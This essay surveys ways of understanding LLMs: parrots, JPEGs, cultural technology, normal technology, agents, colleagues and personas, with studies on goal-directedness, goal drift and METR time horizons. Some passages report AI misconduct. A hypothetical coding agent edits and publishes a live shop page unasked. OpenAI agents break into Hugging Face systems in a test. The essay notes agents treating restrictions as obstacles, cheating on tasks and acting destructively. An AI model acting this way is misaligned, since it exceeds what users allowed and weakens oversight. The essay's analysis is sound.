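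Whether a system can take actions nobody requested depends on the product. An assistant that can only write text cannot book a gym class or change a test file, but one running in an agent loop can do either without being asked.

It is also reasonable to ask about a model's politics, though people may expect a tool to be neutral. Lin calls it a misconception that post-training puts a removable filter over a neutral core, and uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as an example. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but some of the censorship is in the model itself. Independent groups reduced this built-in censorship by training the model further or editing its weights, and largely preserved its scores on standard tests.

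An LLM is therefore a poor instrument for anyone who can't check its output. It works much better when the user can inspect the result directly, as when a bilingual editor asks for a translation.

### Parrots, JPEGs and bullshit

Three well-known slogans about LLMs began as narrower arguments. Lin calls the popular versions folk theories. Each explains the whole technology in terms of one real feature.

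The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced the term "stochastic parrots" in 2021 ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Their paper criticised the growing size of language models, the origins of the training data and the harm that human-like synthetic text can do, but most people remember its claim that models stitch together linguistic forms without reference to meaning. In the popular version of that claim, a chatbot can only repeat what it has read. Much of the paper's criticism would still stand if that version were refuted, because a highly capable model can still rely on badly chosen data.

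Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) gave an early reply to the popular version in *Large Language Models*. They take the prompt "The capital city of the Netherlands is" and accept that the model has to predict the next word. To do that well, the network can represent the phrase's structure, in which "of the Netherlands" gives information about "the capital city", and the relation between the names of the country and the city. Researchers have found representations of these general kinds inside language models, although nobody explicitly trained the models to form them. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that a simple training objective can produce complicated internal machinery, but they leave open whether such machinery amounts to understanding.

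The writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT in 2023 as a blurry JPEG of the text on the web. A JPEG is a compressed picture from which software reconstructs an approximation of the original. This is a good analogy for what training leaves in the weights. The plot of *Hamlet* survives the compression, while the wording of a minor court judgment probably doesn't. But the analogy is misleading about how the missing detail looks to a reader. Small print in a badly compressed photograph looks smudged, so the loss is visible, whereas a language model fills the gap with clear sentences that don't show anything is missing.

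In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Harry Frankfurt's technical definition of "bullshit" to ChatGPT. For Frankfurt, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it. The description fits pretraining well, since the measure of error has no separate term for truth. It fits finished products less well, because developers also reward verified answers in mathematics and code, and many products fetch documents before they reply.

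A defender could answer, perhaps rightly, that none of this makes the system care about truth, but its statements could still be reliable. A salesman who doesn't care about truth will still quote the correct price if he loses his commission for getting it wrong.

### Lin's diagnosis

Lin sorts the popular claims into a matrix that lists what is true in each claim, which of the four distinctions it leaves out, and what mistake follows. The table below condenses the entries relevant here.

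| Popular claim | What is true in it | What it confuses | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Just autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots" | Base models learn to predict the next token | The training objective and the deployed system | Dismissing what a system can do with tools |
| "The average of the internet" | Pretraining produces a distribution over continuations | The distribution and one sample from it | Assuming that bland prose is inevitable |
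| "It just memorises" | Models compress text and sometimes reproduce it word for word | Weights, context and external memory | Treating all output as copied |
| "It understands nothing" | Models lack embodied, human-like minds | Competence and agency | Treating real abilities as trivial |

The table has no separate rows for the JPEG and bullshit slogans. The JPEG slogan fits best under memorisation, because it describes the weights and people extend it to products that may have the original page in their context. The bullshit slogan is closer to the autocomplete claim, because its strongest support comes from the training objective.

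Lin's example against the first claim is GeneGPT, which did far better on genomics questions than language models without its database tools. Against the second claim, Lin cites a result showing that retrieval can also help. On FreshQA, a test of up-to-date knowledge, adding retrieved documents to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0%. GPT-4 was predicting tokens with and without the documents, so no one could have predicted the difference from that fact alone.

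Lin also applies the matrix to publishers' rules for authors. The publisher SAGE warns that LLMs "could inadvertently reproduce significant text chunks from existing sources". This is true, but Lin argues that the warning encourages people to picture an LLM as a lookup table. Suppose a psychologist has a chatbot draft a literature review, finds no matching sentences when she runs it through plagiarism software, and submits it. The draft may still follow another article's argument step by step in different words, without citing it. Lin considers this kind of borrowing more common than verbatim copying, but SAGE's warning does little to make the psychologist check for it.

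The criticism is a little harsh, since a warning about one risk doesn't deny the others. It is also unclear how much the wording matters. Lin cites an analysis which found that about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, but found no detectable difference in rates of AI-assisted writing between journals with and without them. If authors pay so little attention to the rules, a better theory behind them may not change much.

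### Cultural and social technologies

The most developed alternative to seeing an LLM as a mind comes from Farrell, Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) compares LLMs with libraries and print, and with markets and bureaucracies.

Their argument starts with how much people learn from strangers. Cultural technologies such as writing, print, libraries and internet search let people use knowledge that others have gathered. Social technologies such as markets, bureaucracies and elections condense what millions of people know or want into something simple enough to act on. A baker who sees that the price of wheat has risen can buy less of it without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a strike. The price is a lossy summary because she cannot infer the cause from it.

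LLMs combine features of both. They give people access to what others have written, and they condense far more text than anyone could read into a form that people can rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is, in this account, dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's outputs, though the model makes these people hard to see. Shalizi adds that researchers with enough access to a model can trace and measure the influence of particular training documents on what it writes.

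Farrell and colleagues argue that LLMs lack the capacities that produced the knowledge cultural technologies pass on. These capacities let people and other animals act in a changing world, revise their beliefs when things turn out differently than expected, and invent new goals. Someone had to find out which mushrooms were poisonous before a library could hold a book about them. According to Farrell's summary of Gopnik's earlier work with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, an LLM learns from human text and has no direct contact with the things the text describes, so it cannot check a guess by trying it out, and children are better at discovering new causal relationships.

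Shalizi argues that telling a model to "be an agent" makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, which is different from being one. He thinks fearing an uncontrollable LLM makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. He doesn't regard LLMs as trivial, though, because they have learned nearly all the formulas and conventions that much intellectual work depends on. One example is the fixed layout that lets a scientist find the methods in an unfamiliar paper.

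The library model helps users decide what to ask. A chatbot should do well with cover letters and common programming problems, because many people have written about them. It should do worse with something rare or new. The market comparison also raises the question of who gains from what a summary leaves out.

Farrell and Shalizi illustrate this with the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Dealers sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. Elevator owners bought farmers' grain and mixed in just enough good grain for the blend to qualify for a more lucrative grade. The grades saved everyone time, but the farmers bore much of the cost. Something similar could happen if a housing office had an LLM label tenants' letters "urgent" or "routine". Tenants who knew which details earned the "urgent" label would get their boilers repaired sooner.

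The comparison with a library can also make users too trusting. A library keeps its books unchanged, so a reader can return to the page, whereas an LLM generates new text each time. Libraries also have people who select and maintain what they hold, and a chatbot may have no one in that role. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes libraries as organs of collective intelligence and warns that indiscriminate use of LLMs could erode the controls on knowledge that organisations need. Farrell and colleagues would probably agree, since they point out that print acquired editors, peer review and libel law only through long effort.

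Others object that the comparison makes LLMs sound too passive. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that LLMs are becoming social actors, because their responses guide decisions that add up to collective outcomes and shape later AI systems. Its definition of a social actor covers anything whose behaviour influences others within a social system, which would include a stock market. Farrell and Shalizi could therefore accept most of this argument without giving up their view. In 2026 they still maintained that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. In a talk that March, *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), Shalizi described generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis.

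### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the picture of AI as a new species, but their argument is mostly about speed. They present the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

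Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the changes that follow once people adopt those products. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give LLMs as an example of a method, an AI code editor as a product, and people using it to make simple apps as early adoption. Progress at one stage doesn't remove the delays at the next. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic program still has to decide who may use it and who is responsible for its mistakes. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* repeats their example of air traffic control, which still relies on some technology from the middle of the last century.

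For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI systems could improve themselves into superintelligence. In a passage Farrell quotes, they argue that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technical design, so a better design cannot remove them. The practical advice for an ordinary user is to try a product on her own work, because she can't judge from a model's test scores whether the product is useful.

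Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position in their later writing. In May 2025 they argued that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. In September they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which criticized the reasoning of some new supporters. Many readers had become interested in the original essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought one product release was a poor reason to change one's view of where AI was heading, which implies that one impressive release would not refute their position either.

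The weakest part of the argument may be the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is a good one, because a technology can spread slowly and still differ from electricity in a way that matters, for example by choosing its own actions. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, whom Farrell quotes, is sympathetic to the thesis but worries that "normal" implies AI will behave in ways people already understand. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that cars and social media also had social effects nobody could predict from the technology alone.

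A year later, Thompson (2026) still treated their thesis as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Rapid change in how whole industries work would count strongly against the thesis. The recent rise in chatbot use among American adults is weaker evidence against it, because people can ask a chatbot for recipes without changing how they do their jobs.

### Mathematics and long coding tasks

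In 2025, AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but none solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026.

Olympiad problems are new, so their solutions are not in the training text. Anyone who believes that an LLM only looks up stored answers should have expected it to fail on them. The cultural-technology thesis is harder to test this way, because Farrell and colleagues expected LLMs to combine ideas in new ways and even to find patterns that no human could see. Lin adds that AI systems can move well beyond their training data when a program can score each attempt, as it often can in mathematics. One such system, AlphaEvolve, worked on 67 mathematical problems, rediscovering the best-known solution to most and improving on several.

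Defenders of the library model can say that stored techniques and automatic checking should help most in mathematics. But if solving a new problem counts as reorganising old information, it is hard to say how a library differs from a mathematician, who also learned her techniques from other people. The library model is more informative if its defenders keep to Gopnik's narrower claim that LLMs are poor at discovering how the world works by acting in it.

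Long coding tasks come closer to testing that claim. Unlike a card catalogue, a coding agent gets feedback from an environment, although an artificial one. It runs a program, reads the error message, changes something and runs it again. METR's lowest estimate was that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Shalizi's remark about text that merely follows a description of an agent applies to the model, but the deployed system turns that text into actions and returns the results to the model. Lin accepts that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though each run of the model still predicts tokens.

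Farrell and Shalizi have a partial reply, citing 2026 research that found models increasingly become "hot messes" as they reason for longer, in ways that scaling cannot readily fix. This is compatible with METR's result, because a system that completes half of its long tasks can still fail badly at the rest. An agent's weights also stay fixed while it works, so what it discovers one day helps the next only if the product stores it.

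The coding results still seem to be evidence against extending the library model from LLMs to agents. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues judged that all AI systems were very far from human abilities to act in a changing world and learn from it. That judgment is now hard to defend for software, though easier for physical work such as cooking. Their account of where an LLM's knowledge comes from still holds, since the agent's programming ability derives largely from code that people wrote. The results are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, because a better coding agent is progress in methods and products and may take years to change how organisations work.

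### Expecting too little

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as autocomplete is unlikely to trust a court case it invented, but more likely to ignore good help. Lin cites a 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources.

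In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then synthesized the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. Lin attributes this result to the change in workflow, since the model was the same.

We can't tell from either result what the doctors thought GPT-4 was. Some may have distrusted a correct diagnosis, and others may have asked it only for small facts, as if it were a reference book. Thinking of it as a library would encourage the second habit, because people don't expect a library to diagnose a patient. Written cases also make a language model look better than it would in practice, because someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant findings.

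Low expectations can also become outdated without the person noticing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that in October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, dismissed AI agents as slop and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying some new coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." He may have been right about the October products, and trying the new ones quickly changed his mind. Someone who is sure that they are all "just autocomplete" has less reason to try them, because that description fits both a model that fails and a successor that succeeds. A more useful habit is to keep a few tasks that a chatbot has failed at and repeat them whenever the product changes.

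The tool model can also leave people unprepared for a system that does more than they asked. Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent why her checkout page is slow. She expects an explanation and thinks carefully about whether it will be right. She doesn't consider what the agent might do, so she sees no harm in connecting it to the live site. When she returns, the agent has found the cause, rewritten the page and published the new version. The page is faster, but her discount codes no longer work.

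## Treating the system as an agent or a colleague

The shop owner with the slow checkout page would have been more careful if she had thought of her coding assistant as an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome and adjusts them in response to what happens. She would then have asked what it could change and what it might treat as success. Many people go further and treat such a system as a colleague or an intern, which adds expectations about its memory, loyalty and skill.

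### What makes something an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. You assume a system has beliefs and goals, work out what it would be rational to do given those, and predict that the system will do it. Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett contrasted this with the design stance, in which you predict what a system will do from how its makers designed it to work.

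The intentional stance can count too many things as agents. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as it would if it wanted to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this rock in *Discovering Agents* to motivate a stricter test. Under this test, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock fails because it would stay where it is even if someone widened the pipe.

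Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. Now suppose the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has had enough attempts to learn this. A mouse that is after cheese will start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that it slips three times out of four.

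The mouse has to find out about the change, and this condition matters for machines. If an engineer alters a heater so that it cools the room, the old thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most programs that learn from rewards. Training adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program generally doesn't because its weights are fixed.

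An LLM's weights are fixed too, but the contents of its context window can change. If you tell a chat assistant that the "save" button in some program now deletes the file, it will probably advise you not to press it. Whether an LLM passes the test therefore depends largely on whether its context includes information about the change, and an agent loop is one way to add that information.

### The same model, asked once and run in a loop

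Suppose the shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but customers who spend exactly £50 still have to pay for it. The owner pastes her pricing file into a chat and asks how to fix the bug. The model replies that the rule uses "more than 50" where it should use "at least 50", and gives her the corrected line. The correction is right for the file she pasted, but after she makes it, customers who spend exactly £50 still have to pay for delivery, because the checkout page uses a second copy of the rule in another file.

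If she runs the same model in an agent loop, it might go like this:

1. The program that runs the loop puts her request into the context window, along with a description of the commands it accepts: search, read a file, edit a file and run the tests.
2. The model writes a command to run the tests. The program runs them and adds the result to the context. Seven tests pass and one fails, because an order of exactly £50 incurs a delivery charge.
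3. The model writes a command to read the pricing file, and then one that changes "more than" to "at least". The program carries out both.
4. The model runs the tests again, and the same one fails.
5. With this second failure in its context, the model searches for other places where the number 50 appears. The program returns the checkout file.
6. The model edits that file and reruns the tests, and all eight pass. It then writes a message to the owner that contains no command, so the loop ends.

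In both settings the model computes probabilities for the next token, but one setting meets more of the definition of an agent than the other.

| Part of the definition | Asked once | Run in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions | Chooses words; the owner decides what to do | Chooses among the commands on offer |
| Affects the world | Only through the owner | Changes files directly |
| Receives the results | Only if the owner reports them | After every command |
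| Adapts if an action has a different effect | Only if the owner describes the effect | Yes, if the effect shows up in the results |
| Keeps working towards the outcome | Stops after one reply | Continues until it finishes or the program stops it |

Between steps 4 and 5, the system tried something else because its first edit did not have the expected effect. Kenton's test is meant to detect this kind of adaptation. If the owner had pasted the failed result back into her chat, the model might well have suggested looking for a second copy of the rule, but she would then have been running the loop by hand.

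The goal in this example is a sentence the owner typed. A system can meet every condition in the table without having wishes of its own, so calling it an agent is a weaker claim than calling it a mind.

### Degrees of agency

Even the chat setting partly meets several of these conditions, which suggests that agency comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is how far a system can act without direction or oversight. Efficacy combines how much the system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Simulations are the least consequential, the physical world is the most, and settings where the system can act only through people fall in between. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order.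 Generality is the range of tasks the system can do.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles don't put the systems in a single order. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5, because it plays a whole game without help, but scores lower on everything else. The scores are also judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call for better ways to measure each scale. They point out that the profile of the same underlying model can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. But their table can't show how much the tools add, because its two language systems use different models.

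For a user, the four scales are more useful than asking whether the system is an agent. The shop owner mainly misjudged efficacy. She assumed the system could act only through her, but she had given it direct access to her live site.

### How hard the models try

An agent with tools can still pursue its goal half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from skill by defining goal-directedness as

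(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

A weak model that does its best scores 1, while a strong model that doesn't use its abilities scores less.

In one test of goal-directedness, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It may measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings have a random error of about 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately each model measured blocks when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. With four blocks to choose from, two picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.35 cm (both figures are invented). Its goal-directedness is its actual improvement over random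 choice divided by the improvement it was capable of, or 1.35 ÷ 1.8 = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall.

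Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could therefore be pursuing a different goal, rather than having no goal. The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024, and left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. The study shows that a system can run as an agent without using all its abilities, but it doesn't show how fully agents in late 2026 use theirs.

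*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, so the model had some reason to think the key mattered, and a person used to video games might have taken it too.

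Rotating or mirroring the mazes made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to a quirk of the layout. The researchers could also decode a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activations, including its own position and the goal's. This is fairly good evidence that the goal guided the model's behaviour, though objects that merely looked relevant could divert it from the goal.

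An agent also has to keep to its goal on longer tasks. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested tended to drift further from their instructions in long tasks where something in the environment pushed them towards another goal. Newer models do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents told to maximise profits for an imaginary hedge fund largely kept to that goal under pressure. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. A user who passes a half-finished job to another agent should therefore restate the goal, and may do better to leave out the old conversation.

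Many failures don't point towards any goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance. The paper finds that the share due to variance tends to rise on hard tasks. An agent that reliably pursued the wrong aim would produce mostly bias, so these failures look more like accidents. Running a task several times can reveal inconsistent errors, but not a mistake that the agent makes every time.

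### How long a task an agent can finish

Towers and mazes are far from ordinary work. METR's time horizon comes closer because it uses software tasks that skilled people have also done against the clock. METR runs a model on each task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time. With h = 4 hours and b = 1 (invented values), the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

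In January 2026, METR listed a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two best models in the tower study, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was even less certain because it depended on how METR counted cheating. By mid-2026, the best agents could finish many software tasks that take a person a day or two, but nobody could measure their horizons precisely.

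These figures measure how long a person would need for a task, though they are easy to misread as a colleague's working hours. The agent may take much more or less time. The figures also come from software tasks with clear scoring. Most importantly, an agent with a 16-hour horizon fails about half of the 16-hour tasks, and most managers would check a colleague's work on a two-day job if the colleague had that record.

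In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People who thought of AI systems as tools had little reason to expect this. An agent that can work through a long series of obstacles may treat a restriction as another obstacle, so its user has to decide beforehand what it can access.

### Why people recommend the colleague model

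Anthropic's advice on writing prompts has compared Claude to a brilliant new employee with amnesia, and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school has told readers to treat a chatbot like an intern. Both comparisons are meant to change how people ask, since someone who thinks of the system as a search engine types only a few keywords. Someone briefing a new colleague explains what the work is for, who will read it and what to do if something is unclear, and then reads the draft before it goes out.

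A full briefing is likely to help. Yang and colleagues found that language models were poor at guessing requirements specific to a situation, which a new colleague would also need to be told. LLMs have also learned from a vast amount of text in which people ask each other for work and respond. The problems with treating the system as a colleague appear after the briefing, when the user starts to rely on things that are true of human colleagues.

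**Memory.** If you tell a colleague on Monday never to email a certain client directly, you can expect him to remember on Thursday, but an agent may have lost the rule along with Monday's context unless the product stored it. Many products let users write standing instructions in a file that every session loads, which is a better place for the rule than a conversation.

**Accountability.** Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder, then writes that it is sorry and will be more careful. A colleague's apology would be some evidence of future care, because he will remember the incident and has a reputation to protect, but the agent's promise may not last beyond its context window. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the law places duties of loyalty and disclosure on people who act for others, but they describe who is liable for an AI agent's actions as an open question. For now, users are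 safest assuming that they will be held responsible for the deleted folder.

**Stable aims.** People usually expect someone who gives thoughtful advice about honesty to behave honestly at work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of LLM behaviour and warns that models can do well on tests of moral dilemmas, yet act destructively and unreliably as autonomous agents with conflicting goals. A model's assurances about how it would behave are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with access to a company's files.

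People may also ask an agent to choose its own goals, as they would let an experienced colleague decide what to work on next. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people and models in an experiment from cognitive science. Most of the models were more likely than people to pick easy goals and to repeat the same one. Most also favoured the first goal in the list, which people did not. If the shop owner asks an agent which of twelve problems to fix first, she could shuffle the list and ask again to see whether the answer changes.

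### Expecting a human pattern of skills

If a new colleague solves a hard calculus problem, you can safely assume she can do arithmetic. People make similar inferences about LLMs, and as a result a better model can do worse in practice.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses two imaginary models to show how people generalize from what they see a model do. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B is better because it can also do multivariable calculus, though for some reason not single-variable calculus. A user who sees A fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic, but one who sees B solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all of mathematics.

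Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. A answers ten and gets them all right. B answers thirty and gets twenty right and ten wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, A's user scores 10 and B's user scores 20 − 10c. B is the better choice if c is below 1, and A is better if c is above 1.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers ran a large online survey. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, covering subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers used a program to find pairs that were more likely to change them. They collected 18,972 examples.

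People revised their expectations of a model in ways regular enough for a language model to predict. Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to work out which questions people would hand to various LLMs after a short interaction. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but the trend reversed when the consequences were serious. Models such as GPT-4 could then do worse than smaller ones because people would have become overconfident in them.

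The last step relied on predicted choices rather than observations of people handing over real work. Participants also saw only one answer before revising, while someone who has used a chatbot for a year has seen far more of them. The models are old now, and people have fewer chances to be wrong about a model with fewer gaps. The mechanism should still apply wherever an LLM's strengths and weaknesses aren't where people expect them.

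*Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (2024) describes such a gap in one LLM, which could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32 but not (7/5)x + 31. A person who can do the first can do the second, because the method is the same. But the first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears in many texts. Researchers can also overlook such gaps. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns them that a model may define a concept such as metaphor correctly and still fail to apply it in ways people find easy.

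Later work suggests that people form an overall impression of the system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants worked with a simulated AI on several unrelated tasks. When they ended one task 10 points more confident in the AI, they began the next about 3 to 4 points more confident, even though they had learned nothing about the second task from the first. Carrying confidence over in this way would be sensible with a colleague, since a person who is careful with one job is often careful with the next. With an LLM, someone may trust a calculation because the system wrote a good letter, or avoid using it for a task it does well because it made one silly error on another.

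A good colleague would also warn you when she couldn't do a job. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that LLMs were overconfident about which tasks they could complete, and stayed overconfident partway through multi-step tasks. Some models, especially Claude models, became much less overconfident after seeing their own failures, but all remained somewhat overconfident. When an agent accepts a job without hesitation, its user therefore learns little about whether it can do the job.

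### Where these attributions predict well

People can still have good reason to describe LLMs in terms of beliefs and goals. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that people attribute such states to each other because doing so is useful. We can't observe another person's beliefs, but assuming they exist lets us predict what that person will do without studying their brain. On this view, attributing beliefs and goals to an LLM is justified to the extent that it helps us predict what the LLM will do.

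Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this directly. They gave various LLMs 500 cases of each of three tasks: judging whether a patient has kidney disease, working out who has a secret role in a game of Werewolf, and forecasting the results of a social science experiment. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, such as the chance that the patient was ill. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient if missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone who follows that instruction consistently should order the test whenever they think the chance of illness is above one third.

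The researchers then used a model's answers to some of the questions to estimate a single number z, its degree of belief, and used z to predict the other answers. For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z,

so that a stronger belief makes the matching action steadily more likely. If the model's answers depended mainly on the wording of each question, one number could not predict them well. The researchers scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score about 0.5. The most capable LLMs scored 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even for kinds of decision, and whole subject areas, that the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

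This is strong evidence that it is useful to describe capable models as having beliefs, at least for questions with two possible answers. It is also evidence against the expectation that an LLM's judgements will become inconsistent whenever the wording changes. But the study measures consistency rather than accuracy, and a model could be consistently wrong about a patient. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs changed noticeably as it reasoned, so a prediction based on its initial beliefs may no longer hold by the time it acts.

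This success is compatible with the failures of the colleague model. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) distinguishes "shallow" concepts such as belief and desire, which depend little on how a system works inside, from "deep" ones, which depend on it more. Predicting that a model's decision will match its stated probability needs only a shallow concept. Predicting that it will remember a promise, or that it can do the easy version of a task because it did the hard one, assumes that it remembers and learns as people do, which may not be true of an LLM.

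Suppose the shop owner asks her agent how likely a planned update is to break the site, and it answers 30%. If she has told it not to go ahead when the risk is above 10%, she can reasonably expect it to recommend waiting. She should still back up the site in case the true risk is higher, and save the 10% limit where tomorrow's session will load it.

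## Treating the system as a character played by a predictor

When the shop owner's agent puts the risk of an update at 30%, she can use that figure to predict what it will recommend. But the same LLM might give a different figure if she asked it to write as a reckless gambler, so it isn't obvious whose estimate the 30% is. Some researchers think people should talk about chat assistants the way readers talk about fictional characters. Readers can discuss what Sherlock Holmes believes about a footprint without supposing that the book believes anything. In these researchers' account, the LLM is a predictor that can play many different characters, and the user is talking to one of them.

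### From simulators to the persona selection model

In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that language models learn to represent the people who might have written a text, because a writer's beliefs and aims help to predict the next words. The same year, the pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators", an essay that distinguished the LLM from the characters it simulates. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and his co-authors described chatbot behaviour as role play.

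Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named the idea and collected the evidence for it in *The Persona Selection Model*, but they do not claim to have originated it. All three work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and outsiders cannot repeat some of their tests because those tests used unreleased base models.

The theory starts with pretraining. In one example, a Claude base model continues a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from her former colleague David but doesn't know he is after the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pretraining text contains millions of such people, real and fictional, along with robots and chatbots. A model that predicts them well can also write as these characters, which are called personas.

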